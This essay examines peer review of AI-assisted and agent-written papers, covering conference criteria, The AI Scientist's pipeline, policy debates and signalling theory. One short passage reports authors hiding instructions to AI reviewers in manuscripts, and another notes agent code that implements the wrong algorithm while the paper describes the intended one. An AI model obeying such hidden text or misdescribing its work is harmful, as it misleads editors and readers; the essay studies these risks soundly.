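# Peer review of machine-written papers: judging the contribution and not the writing

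## What reviewers are asked to judge, and how agents write papers

Peer review is the assessment of a research manuscript by experts in its field, usually before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. The experts have to infer how good the research is mostly from the manuscript's prose, figures and references. Until recently only people could write such a document, and it generally took them months. An agent is a language model (an AI system trained to produce text) that also uses tools and carries out many steps by itself. Some agents can now pick a research question, run computer experiments on it and write up the outcome as a fluent paper in less than a day. This makes it harder to tell what a well-written manuscript shows about the research behind it.

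### From submission to decision

A manuscript sent to a journal goes first to an editor. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), does not require a journal to send a manuscript to reviewers, or to follow their advice if it does. An editor who sees no prospect of publishing a manuscript can reject it at once, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise the editor finds reviewers, reads their reports and then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks the authors to revise it. The same reviewers often look at the revised version. PLOS ONE covers all the sciences, and its *Guidelines for Reviewers* set a target of ten days for a report. Its editors do not decide by counting reviewers' votes. When reviewers disagree fundamentally, the editor may show each of them the other reports and ask for further comments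 before deciding.

The most prestigious venues in computer science are conferences, where everyone submits by the same deadline. ICML (2026), a large machine-learning conference, set deadlines of 28 January for papers and 12 March for reviews, and scheduled decisions for 30 April. The handbook for NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, tells authors to upload an anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text. The organisers may desk-reject a paper that exceeds the page limit, shrinks the margins or reveals who wrote it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, also counts a missing limitations section as grounds for desk rejection. Most of these rules concern form, which software can check before submission.

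Reviewers at NeurIPS then bid for the papers they would like to read, receive their assignments and write reviews with scores. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews in a short report called the meta-review. The authors may answer in writing but may not send a revised paper. After the reviewers discuss the paper, the area chair and a more senior colleague make the decision. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, so their judgment depends heavily on those nine pages.

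### The criteria, and four papers that pull them apart

ICML reviewers give each paper a mark from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation, significance and originality. NeurIPS (2026) uses nearly the same four in its reviewing guidelines, but calls them quality, clarity, significance and originality. Soundness is whether the methods and evidence support the claims. Significance is how much the result matters to a field if it is right. Originality, or novelty, is how much a paper's idea, method or result differs from what people already knew. Novelty and significance together make up a paper's contribution, which is what it adds to knowledge if its claims are true.

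The presentation category covers both the writing and how clearly the authors place their work among earlier studies. Both conferences hold that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results. Polish is narrower and covers only the surface quality of a manuscript: fluent prose, clean figures, standard structure and correct formatting. A polished paper can still omit a setting that another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment.

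Neither conference has a separate score for depth, meaning how far a paper's question, method and evidence go beyond what a competent person could produce through routine work. Reviewers who care about depth have to reflect it in their other scores or overall recommendation. Depth is different from complexity. ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers against faulting a method for being too simple, since the aim is to solve the problem and simple solutions tend to be less brittle.

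Four invented papers show how far these qualities can diverge.

- A hospital team spends six years sequencing bacteria from its wards and works out that a resistant strain has been spreading through the sink drains, when everyone had assumed it went from patient to patient. The English is clumsy, the main finding turns up on page eleven and two of the graphs have no units. The paper is deep and badly written.
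- A student replaces one standard part of an image classifier with another standard part, tests it on three public datasets and gains 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The prose is clear, the figures are handsome and the numbers are right. Anyone trained in the field could have put it together in a week, and nobody learns why the accuracy rose. The paper is shallow and polished.
- A chemist counts the semicolons in twenty years of chemistry articles, with a plan fixed in advance and faultless statistics, and finds that they have become 3% rarer. Nobody had counted them before, so the result is even novel. It is sound but trivial.
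- A company announces a cheap blood test that picks up pancreatic cancer two years before any symptoms. It would save many lives if it worked. Unfortunately the cancer patients' samples had sat in the freezer longer than the healthy volunteers' samples, and the test picks up time in the freezer. The result is important but wrong.

Many people care about the student's problem, but the work on it goes no further than routine steps. The chemist may have worked for years on something nobody needs.

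Venues differ in which of these papers they would want. ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact. A rigorous paper may make a modest contribution, and a potentially important idea still has to meet the same technical standard. The NeurIPS guidelines give an example that fails on novelty alone. A linear classifier, which separates two groups of data with a straight line, cannot separate groups with a curved border between them. This matters a lot, and authors could prove it rigorously and explain it clearly, but readers would already know it.

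PLOS ONE leaves importance out of the decision and asks whether the work is technically rigorous, ethical and intelligible, so the semicolon count might well be accepted. The biology and medicine journal eLife has abolished the accept-or-reject decision after review. Its editors and reviewers instead publish an assessment with one scale for the significance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and another for the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". One of eLife's made-up examples pairs a "fundamental" discovery about how cells move with "inadequate" functional analyses, and the blood test would presumably get a similar assessment. ACL Rolling Review's advice would help the hospital team, because it tells reviewers to give better science more weight than better "journalistic skills" as long as the writing is clear enough.

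### AI-assisted and agent-written papers

Authors hand over very different amounts of their work to language models. An AI-assisted paper is written by people who used a language model for part of the work, often only the wording. In an agent-written paper, agents produced most of the idea, the experiments and the text. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, describe who does each task across the range from all-human to all-machine research. At the automated end, AI does everything from the idea to the writing, an AI or nobody checks the quality, and it is unclear who is responsible for the result. What they call vibe researching is somewhat less automated: a person supplies the idea, steers and checks, while agents search the literature, write the code and draft the text. Such a paper fits neither definition neatly, because agents wrote most of the words but the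 question and the judgement came from a person.

The same software can produce papers with or without human help. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that goes from a field of study to a finished paper on its own, but also lets a person step in at any stage to improve the draft.

Who or what produced a paper is a separate question from how good it is, and under the conferences' rules reviewers are not always told. NeurIPS expects authors to describe agents and language models that form an important, original or non-standard part of the method, but does not require them to mention help with editing or basic coding. It also bars agents from being authors, so a person has to take responsibility for every paper. ICML allows AI tools in both writing and research and holds authors responsible for all the content. It treats submitting low-quality generated material, or "AI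 slop", as misconduct.

### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, does research only in machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. One version starts from code that a person supplies, and a freer version writes its own. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the system works. One of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of review at a conference workshop.

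The user first names a subfield. The system then builds an archive of possible directions, and for each it generates a title, an argument for why the idea is interesting and a plan of experiments. In the version with supplied code, the model also scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, and drops any idea that too closely resembles published work.

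A human author about to spend a year on a question had good reason to ask first whether the answer would be worth having, so the paper's existence was some evidence that an informed person thought it was. A paper by an agent that can try out many ideas with little time or effort lacks that evidence, though its introduction explains why the question matters in much the same way. The literature check does not make up for this, because it removes near-copies, and a trivial idea can easily be unlike anything in print. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent took five papers from question to final version without research input from people. AI reviewers, meaning language models that review or score manuscripts, rated the papers' novelty and generality low.

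The system searches the literature again when it writes its section on related work. It runs up to 20 rounds of queries and generates a short justification for citing each possible reference, which then guides how the text uses that reference. Well-chosen references used to imply that the author had read the literature. An author who could place a result between two rival accounts had to know both, and probably also knew which questions in the area were already settled. A search and a generated justification can produce the same paragraph without anyone having that knowledge. Lu and colleagues also list inaccurate citations among the system's common failures, though a reviewer can at least look those up.

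The experiments are the most elaborate part. In the freer version they have four stages: getting a basic version of the idea to work, tuning its settings, carrying out the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see what each contributes. Within each stage the system searches a tree of attempts, where each node holds one attempt's plan, program, results and figures. A language model writes the plan and the code, and the system runs the code. If the program crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a missing legend or a misleading graph also makes the node buggy. The system then extends several nodes at once, sometimes picking a buggy one to repair and otherwise picking a working one to improve, with a model ranking the candidates on things like performance and plot quality.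 At the end of the stage a model chooses the best attempt, and the next stage starts from it. Additional nodes repeat an experiment from different random starting points so the paper can report averages and standard deviations.

Ablations and repeated runs used to be a fair sign of care, because they are tedious and authors in a hurry skip them. An agent runs them as a scheduled step. They are still evidence for the result, but a reader can no longer infer from them that a careful person spent weeks with the data and would have noticed something odd. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of such systems, that generated code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. The manuscript may still describe the intended algorithm. The abandoned branches of the tree are also hard to see from the text. A reviewer would need the research records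 (the code, data, logs, plans and failed runs behind the paper) to learn how many attempts the agent abandoned and why.

The system then writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template from its notes and plots. It revises the draft over several passes, using a formatting checker and the image-reading model to find faults, such as a caption that does not match its figure. In the freer version, the whole process typically takes from several hours to a little over 15. Lemire (2026), a journal editor, writes in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* that a paper used to take "massive effort" and that a highly productive professor might manage five solid manuscripts a year. Kong and colleagues put the cost of a paper from The AI Scientist at roughly $15, and report that another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days. The professor would need twenty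 years to write that many, though Lemire was counting only solid manuscripts.

Before language models wrote papers, many authors found holes in their arguments while trying to explain them. A clear account of a difficult method also suggested that its author understood the method, but a language model can describe a method clearly even when its own code implements it incorrectly.

Last, a component called the Automated Reviewer reads the finished PDF. It follows the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and generates five independent reviews with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. A model acting as area chair then merges them into a single verdict. Some newer pipelines extend this step. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a review agent criticises the draft, a rebuttal agent runs extra experiments, and a meta-review agent decides whether the paper is ready for submission. If it is not, the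 system returns to its ideas and experiments and repeats the cycle until the meta-review agent approves the paper.

When a human-written manuscript already answered the obvious objections, the author's colleagues had often read it, and some of them knew the subject better than the author did. An automated revision loop can produce a paper that answers the same objections without any colleague having read it. Because the loop removes the faults that a reviewer using a standard form would notice, the remaining faults will probably be harder to find with that form.

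Lu and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas and a lack of deep methodological rigour among their system's common failures. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it ran on, and the team's own Automated Reviewer scored its papers higher with each generation of model. Feng and Liu call the wider risk "polished mediocrity". Some agent-written papers may be excellent, and others will resemble the student's image classifier, with the ablations and error bars in place. Reviewers need a way to tell them apart when every manuscript reads well.

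## Five views of what peer review should do

Editors, reviewers and authors disagree about how peer review should respond to fluent papers that take almost no effort to write. Some want to know who or what produced a paper and would reject some papers on that basis. Others would judge the work regardless of its origin. Some would let machines check soundness so that experts can concentrate on the contribution, some want reviewers to see more than the manuscript, and some think careful reading is impossible until fewer papers arrive. Many people hold several of these views. Nearly all accept the rule, which journals had settled by late 2026, that a person must take responsibility for every paper.

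### The rules in late 2026

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals in January. According to Journal Metrics, the section bars AI tools from authorship and requires authors to disclose any use of them at submission. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, also rules out AI authors and holds people responsible for the parts that AI produced, according to Balospe's fact sheet *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*.

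Beyond that, the rules differ. Springer Nature, in the same fact-sheet, exempts copy-editing with AI from disclosure. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* asks authors to declare AI-generated text in the acknowledgments or a footnote, as they would a language-editing service, and to describe AI used for analysis in the methods, as they would any other software. John Benjamins' *AI policy* asks for a declaration that the author properly oversaw the tool. MedBound Times' *No AI Authors, No Fake Citations* describes one journal that requires every prompt and software version and another that only tells authors to "be honest".

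The machine-learning conference ICLR has an unusually detailed rule on AI use. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use in every paper, which does not count towards the page limit. In this section, authors must disclose whether a language model proposed hypotheses, designed or implemented methods, helped with proofs or interpreted results. ICLR recommends but does not require disclosure for drafting the text, finding a research topic or spotting a gap in the literature. It treats a substantial falsehood from a language model as the authors' own breach of the ethics code and may desk-reject the paper. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) announced that it would also desk-reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it.

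A scheme in The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, draws a similar line. Researchers need not declare that AI helped generate ideas, on the grounds that this doesn't affect reproducibility, but they should declare that it helped design the study, which then calls for moderate scrutiny. Both schemes focus on steps that could make a result wrong, so they reveal little about whether any person thought the question worth asking.

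Some venues restrict the use of AI in writing papers. JAMA's updated guidance, which RheumNow (2026) summarised in August, forbids authors to generate references with AI and says AI should not write opinion pieces or letters. The management journal OBHDP discourages authors from generating substantial portions of a manuscript with AI, which its *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing* calls close to "ghostwriting". *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025) explains that reviewers often face tighter limits than authors, partly to keep manuscripts confidential.

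### Origin matters

People usually want to know how a paper was produced so that someone can be held accountable for it. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that research agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. The responsibility falls on the scientists who use them, who must supervise the agent, disclose accurately what it did, and respond to concerns from colleagues and the public. The last duty depends on the other two. For example, if a reader asks why a trial left out eleven patients, a scientist who didn't follow the agent's work can only ask the agent.

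Co-authors have the same interest, since each puts their name to the whole paper. In *Show Us the Prompts*, Boudry passes on stories of scholars who co-wrote an article and found out late that they had mostly been working with a machine.

The other common reason is reviewers' time, which most give unpaid. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) describes editors in applied linguistics and writing studies whose submissions have doubled or tripled in a year, and authors who complete all the requested revisions in one evening. A paper can now take less work to write than to review. Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* therefore calls on publishers to check for AI authorship at submission, before the paper reaches a volunteer reviewer.

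Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) sets out the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that knowing an expert wrote a text gives readers some evidence of how good its reasoning is, "even if the text is exactly the same". He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers need this extra evidence because they have little time and, even slightly outside their own specialism, a limited grasp of the details. He thinks experts' choice of words reflects sensitivities that they may not know they have. An expert who merely approves a machine's draft does not add these sensitivities to it, because agreeing with a sentence takes far less thought than writing one, and it is easy to let an approximate word through.

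One commenter on the same page had noticed something similar as a reader. The commenter used to assume that a difficult passage by a person made sense and would reward the effort, but had no such confidence in a difficult passage by Claude.

Another commenter, Dale Miller, objected that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that a paper's origin hardly matters afterwards. That may be right for the journal's readers, but a reviewer has to read the paper before it has been accepted. A more serious limit seems to be that Schwitzgebel compares a language model with an expert, while a reviewer who doesn't know the author's name would learn only that the author was human, and plenty of weak papers have human authors.

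Some people in the humanities go further and treat a work's origin as part of its value. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) argues that philosophy, like literature, expresses a particular person's history and outlook, so it is "crucial where one's ideas come from". Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* holds that academic writing rests on a presumption of authenticity, and that signing a chatbot's text "feels fraudulent" even when the text expresses the signer's ideas accurately. Neither argument would matter much to someone who wants to know whether a drug works.

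NeurIPS has acted on such concerns in its track for position papers, which argue for a view. Its 2026 policy required authors to write these papers substantially themselves. NeurIPS cited the risk to individual projects and to the review system, and added that even coherent machine text raises questions about who deserves the credit. It enforced the policy with Pangram, commercial software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. It decided to desk-reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and to request evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123.

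BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* relays a rejected author's complaint and suggests that the procedure may be circular. The organisers considered both the detector's score and the author's declaration. If they doubt the declaration because the score is high, and then reject the paper because the declaration is apparently false, both pieces of evidence in effect come from the detector.

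### Judge only the work

Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, calls the question of who really wrote a manuscript a "pseudo-problem" in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026). A journal certifies that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution. Reviewers can assess the argument, the evidence and the use of the literature, but they have never been able to tell who wrote the sentences. Many journals hide authors' names from reviewers because the names have no bearing on a manuscript's merits, and by the same reasoning, neither does whether a machine helped.

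He also thinks editors couldn't police origin. He argues that light editing defeats text detectors, and that the detectors mistake the prose of second-language writers for a machine's. Editors cannot verify what authors disclose, and few disclose using AI. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7% at two groups of medical journals. If disclosure brings suspicion, it penalizes honest authors. Eli Alshanetsky, commenting on Schwitzgebel's argument, adds that a requirement nobody can verify leaves editors to rely on pledges and "subjective sniff tests". Authors whom editors already trust will then do better than strangers, which undermines anonymous review.

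Schuklenk thinks a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who suffers professionally if they are not. He and Pennock agree that a human must answer for the paper, but Pennock also wants the agent's role disclosed. For Schuklenk, submitting a paper makes a person accountable for it, and he would leave credit to hiring and promotion committees.

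The guarantor protects readers better against fabrication than against shallowness. Schuklenk receives two or three article-length manuscripts a week from some individuals, and it is hard to see how they check all of them properly. The threat of sanctions may stop some from inventing references, but nobody disciplines an author for a trivial paper, so reviewers would still receive shallow work.

Peter Singer, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, reaches a similar conclusion based on the purpose of journals. In an essay for Project Syndicate, Singer (2026) says that journals exist to advance knowledge and understanding by publishing the best work in a field. If the best available reviewers, human and AI, agree that a machine-generated article meets that standard, he sees no reason to reject it. Claiming to have written it would be dishonest, but disclosure removes that objection.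 Contributors would describe themselves as author, co-author (with people or AI), prompter, or "corresponding agent", someone who only submits the article and deals with the editors. The journal would check the description with a detector and publish both the role and the detector's estimate. Singer accepts that this works only while detectors stay ahead of software that disguises machine text, and he limits his argument to the humanities and social sciences.

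Hadsell and colleagues likewise want philosophy journals to assess excellence, not authorship. Their Sponsorship Model would require a human author to sponsor every AI-written article, to keep the queue of submissions from growing without end. They would let individual journals continue to publish only human authors, as some journals publish only undergraduates.

This side's best examples come from mathematics. When *Daily Nous* published Schwitzgebel's argument in July 2026, the commenter Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not be worth reading. Another commenter pointed out that an AI had already proved a conjecture, and thought it would be a form of discrimination to dismiss such a proof because of its origin. A contributor to Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should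 You Do?* (2026) thinks philosophy papers should be treated the same way as proofs, since both are valuable for the understanding they give readers. The analogy is weaker for experiments, because readers can follow a proof line by line but cannot tell from an article whether anyone took the measurements.

In *Against the Suspicion of Machines*, the legal scholar d'Aspremont (2026) disputes the premise that a text ever came solely from its author's mind. He thinks the "permanent sniff test" now applied to manuscripts protects this romantic myth. He says critics of AI would do better to attack its environmental harm and the concentration of capital behind it.

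The philosopher Kyle van Oosterum, quoted by Weinberg (2026) in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, offers a compromise. Other things equal, authors may ask a language model to do anything they may acceptably ask a person to do. A model may therefore transcribe interviews, suggest cuts and raise objections to a thesis. But authors may not take credit for an article the model wrote, because they may not take credit for a human ghostwriter's article either. The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* seems to pass this test. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, recounts that in August 2026 the journal knowingly published an article written mostly by AI and said so, hoping to start a debate.

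Kevin Munger, a political scientist and journal editor, titled his essay *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (2026), but much of his reasoning rests on grounds other than quality. He begins with violations of disclosure rules. Within two months, three reputable journals had asked him to review papers that he judged largely or substantially machine-generated. All three required disclosure, but each paper's statement was missing or incomplete. He told the editors, who said they would do nothing, and some said their publishers had forbidden them to enforce the rule. He considers this worse than having no clear rule, since the least scrupulous authors get ahead.

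Munger's short-term suggestion is to run every article through Pangram and let journals decide what score to accept. His colleague Drew Dimmery worries that a detector would stay in the system long after it stopped working well. They agree on a simpler approach, which is for editors to desk-reject aggressively. Editors have full discretion to do this, and Munger guesses that getting a paper to a first decision through review takes them about 20 times as long as a desk rejection, not counting the reviewers' hours. Prose that falls below academic standards should be sufficient reason to reject a paper, and editors needn't mention AI. For a special issue of the journal JQD that Munger is helping to edit, the editors assume that authors use AI at every stage and ask that they verify the outputs and that the outputs "actually be good".

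Munger would therefore reject papers on the same grounds as Schuklenk and Singer, though his motive is to save time and he would happily use a detector as well. Screening for bad prose will catch a manuscript that someone generated with one prompt and never reread. But it would also send the student's image classifier paper from the previous section, with its clear prose and handsome figures, straight to reviewers, and it might stop the hospital team's clumsy account of the sink drains. An editor who rejects a paper for "bad prose" when the real complaint is that it sounds like Claude would also be applying the sniff test. Munger's argument would be stronger if editors could desk-reject for a shallow question as quickly as for poor writing.

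### Divide the labour

Some people would have different readers check soundness and judge contribution, because the two tasks require different knowledge. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) argue for this division in finance and accounting in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* A reader can check against the paper itself whether the evidence supports the interpretation, but whether the question matters depends on the paper's place in a changing literature and on what "a field run by people will value". They conclude that a language model can do the technical check, while people should continue to judge contribution. They also cite a well-known guide for referees, according to which most submissions in their field are correct, so the decision often depends on importance. If so, experts now spend part of their scarce time on checks that affect the decision less.

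They therefore criticise both bans and enthusiastic adoption. In their view, a ban loses a useful check, and a journal that passes on a model's overall score mixes that check with a worthless verdict on importance. Some venues already separate the check from the verdict. *Econometrica* runs conditionally accepted papers through an AI tool that looks for technical and expository problems. The AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, carried no scores or recommendations.

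Joshua Gans, an economist, suspects that about half the reviews he has received on his own papers came substantially or wholly from AI. He proposes that editors generate an AI report on each submission, then use a language model to show what each referee's report adds to it. A referee who pasted the paper into a chatbot would add almost nothing. Referees could still use AI as much as they liked, since the editor wants whatever the AI report left out.

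Zhao Bin, of Fudan University, defends a similar arrangement in Huxiu's *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026). He was answering Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, who had argued that AI was making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Zhao accepts that invented citations and extra checking are real problems, but regards them as growing pains. He would eventually like AI to do the rough screening and pattern recognition, and people to judge innovation and ethics.

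The information scientist Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, doubts that AI models are ready to do their share of reviewing. Developers train models on people's preferences, and the models he studied lean towards caring and tolerance of others' views. These qualities suit an assistant, but a reviewer often has to tell people that their work isn't good enough.

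Authors will also adapt to AI review. Lu, Luo and Yu warn that authors may write to raise the model's score, and some have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Agents that already revise their drafts using feedback from an AI reviewer can adapt faster than people, so a journal's machine check may flag few problems in the papers that most worry editors.

Lu, Luo and Yu also leave unclear how permanent the division should be. They write that models do "not yet" judge importance as editors do, which suggests that a better model could take over that judgment. Elsewhere they call importance the margin that a field cannot delegate, and if they mean that as a principle, better models would not change it.

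### Look beyond the manuscript

Long before language models, some researchers thought that reviewers were judging the wrong thing. *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (Buckheit and Donoho, 1995), drawing on an idea of the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, described an article in computational science as "merely advertising of the scholarship". The scholarship itself was the software and the full set of instructions that produced the figures. This distinction matters more when agents do the research, because only the research records would show reviewers that the code and the manuscript disagree, or that the paper leaves out forty failed runs.

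The records would also show who did the work. Agents usually keep logs, and a log of the prompts and runs is much better evidence of what a person contributed than a guess based on prose style. Boudry's title asks for the prompts, and at least one journal already requires them. In philosophy, where there may be no data or code, the prompts and drafts might be the only records.

In another version, the Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and the method before the results exist, and the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds. The psychologist Chris Chambers, who introduced the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, wanted to stop editors from favouring striking results. The format also suits machine-written papers because reviewers have to ask whether the answer would be worth having before there is an attractive figure to distract them, and while they can still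 improve the design.

Both remedies have drawbacks. Records take longer to read than a nine-page paper, and reviewers are already short of time. A dishonest author could also have an agent fabricate a convincing log. Registered Reports rely on it being expensive or risky to do the study first and write the plan afterwards. When an agent can finish the experiments overnight, an author could run fifty studies and submit a "plan" for the one that worked. The format should be harder to abuse in a clinical trial, where patients have to enrol after the plan is approved.

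### Reduce the flood

All these proposals need somebody to read carefully, and some people think there will be too many papers for any method of reviewing to work. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who expects a single academic to be able to write thousands of empirical papers a year. The essay calls hundreds more plausible. It predicts that the papers will be methodologically sound and narrowly useful, but mostly not very interesting. Reviewers looking for errors would have no reason to reject them.

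*Time for Slow Philosophy* explains why better filtering alone won't discourage authors from submitting machine-written papers. If these papers are accepted a third as often as an author's own, an author who can produce more than three times as many will still get more accepted. Authors whose papers are usually rejected have even less to lose. Every rejected paper has also already taken some of an editor's time and perhaps a reviewer's.

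The essay endorses a proposal that the philosopher Jennifer Whiting made in 2015. Candidates for tenure or promotion would choose their best work, three to five articles or one book, and the committee would ignore everything else. A new article would then help a career only if it was better than one of those already chosen. The obvious objection is that this penalises people who do a lot of good-enough work. The essay argues that the present system favours quantity so heavily that some correction is justified anyway. A university can adopt the rule without knowing which papers a machine wrote, though it cannot do much alone if other employers keep counting publications.

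Two disputes concern who should bear the burden. The editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expect more than 2,000 submissions in 2026 and have proposed remedies aimed at authors. Belshaw (2026) argues in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* that they should have blamed the publishing industry and the pressure to publish or perish. Zhao tells Thorp much the same thing, that AI merely made cheating easier in a system that already rewarded it.

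Limits on submissions would act faster than career reform. In *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, Jones (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv has decided to cap each person's submissions. A subtler standard would be based on the author's effort. In *The unwritten and the unread*, the law professor Sag, who reads 60 to 80 submissions a year for two academic roundtables, wants to know how much work, and what kind, an author should do before asking others to read a paper.

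### Combinations and conflicts

Some of these positions are compatible. A journal could require disclosure, withhold it from reviewers until they submit their reports, and then publish it with the paper. This would meet Singer's demands and most of Pennock's. Machine checks also work well with research records, because software can compare code with a methods section more thoroughly than a volunteer can. Rewarding fewer papers would help everyone who has to read them, whatever they think of machine-written papers.

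The views conflict most sharply over an excellent paper that everyone knows an agent wrote. Singer would publish it, but the NeurIPS position-paper track would reject it, and Schwitzgebel thinks philosophy journals should too. Disclosure forms cannot settle this disagreement because both sides already know that an agent wrote the paper.

Other conflicts are about time. Asking reviewers to read logs and code makes each review take longer, which adds to the strain on overloaded journals. Munger's quick desk rejections save reviewers time at one journal, but the author can send the same paper to another the same day. Caps prevent this if enough venues share them, but they also hold back a productive author's good papers along with the poor ones. If agents begin to produce many important results, a strict cap would keep out the work that Singer wants journals to publish.

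Several of the disagreements would narrow if people knew more about how reviewing works in practice:

- Does good writing still say anything about the research? Munger's desk rejections for bad prose make sense only if it does.
- Can reviewers tell that a machine wrote a paper? If neither they nor text detectors can, rules about origin bind only honest authors. Schuklenk's worry about people writing in a second language depends on how detectors go wrong.
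- How have agent-written papers fared with expert readers? If almost all of them are shallow, origin is a useful shortcut. The more good ones there are, the more it costs to reject them unread.
- Can reviewers judge depth reliably, and does training help? Anyone who would judge only the work has to assume that reviewers can recognise good work, or can learn to.
- Can AI reviewers judge contribution? The proposed division of labour assumes that they can't, and that they are good at checking soundness.
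- Is the manuscript enough to judge by? Asking for records or plans is worth the extra reading only if they reveal faults that the paper hides.
- Do limits on submissions protect careful reviewing? Reviewers might read more carefully with fewer papers to read, or authors might find ways around the limits.

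## Does good writing still say anything about the research?

Until recently, many reviewers formed a first opinion of a paper from how it looked. In *Academic Reviewing Is Not Fun Anymore*, a reviewer recalls that "you could tell a bad paper just from its looks". A sloppy paper sometimes contained a good idea, but usually it didn't, so rejecting it felt safe. Now every manuscript is well worded and seems plausible, so the reviewer needs more time to work out whether the method is any good.

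### Why a cheap sign tells readers less

Good prose was useful to reviewers because strong researchers produced it more often than weak ones did, though it never made an experiment sound. Economists would call it a signal, as in Michael Spence's 1973 model. In that model, an employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can see whether the applicant has done something laborious, such as earning a degree. If the work is easier for able people, they are more likely to think it worth doing, so the employer has a reason to prefer people with degrees, even if they learned nothing useful. But if anyone could earn the degree in an afternoon, it would no longer help the employer choose.

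*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. A "mental proof" is a visible act that certifies something others can't see, such as what a person knows or intends. It can lose its value as proof when AI makes the act easy. A clear account of a difficult method used to be a mental proof.

An invented example shows how much a reader can lose. A journal receives 200 papers, of which 100 are strong and 100 are weak. Before language models, 80% of the strong papers and 30% of the weak ones are polished. An editor picks up a polished paper and wants to know how likely it is to be strong. By Bayes' rule, the answer is the number of polished strong papers divided by the number of all polished papers:

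80 / (80 + 30) = 73%

Without looking at the prose, the editor would have said 50%, so polish was well worth noticing. Then language models arrive, and 95% of the strong papers and 90% of the weak ones are polished:

95 / (95 + 90) = 51%

The papers are exactly as good as before, and the editor now learns almost nothing from the prose.

Rough prose is still evidence against a paper, though weaker evidence than it was. An unpolished paper used to have a 22% chance of being strong (20 out of 90) and now has a 33% chance (5 out of 15). The bigger change is that far fewer papers are unpolished. Before language models, an editor who followed Munger's suggestion from the previous section and desk-rejected every badly written paper would have removed 70 of the 100 weak papers, along with 20 strong ones. Now the same policy would remove ten weak papers and five strong ones, and the other 90 weak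 papers would go on to reviewers.

Making papers easier to write may also increase the number of weak submissions. If that number doubles to 200, only a third of all submissions are strong, and a polished paper has a 35% chance of being strong (95 out of 275). An editor who still trusts polish as much as before will be wrong about most polished papers.

Language models can also make polish a better sign of a strong paper. If they help only researchers with strong papers, so that 95% of those papers are polished while weak papers stay at 30%, the chance that a polished paper is strong rises slightly, to 76%. This could happen where good researchers write in a second language, like the hospital team with the sink drains. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments on hiring and start-up investing. When applicants and founders could use ChatGPT, the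 people judging them became 4–9% less accurate overall, but more accurate about those from non-English-speaking countries.

The clearest evidence from a real market also concerns jobs. On Freelancer.com, people bid for small programming jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how well each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better raised the writer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, which came from people who put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailored proposals no longer predicted who would finish.

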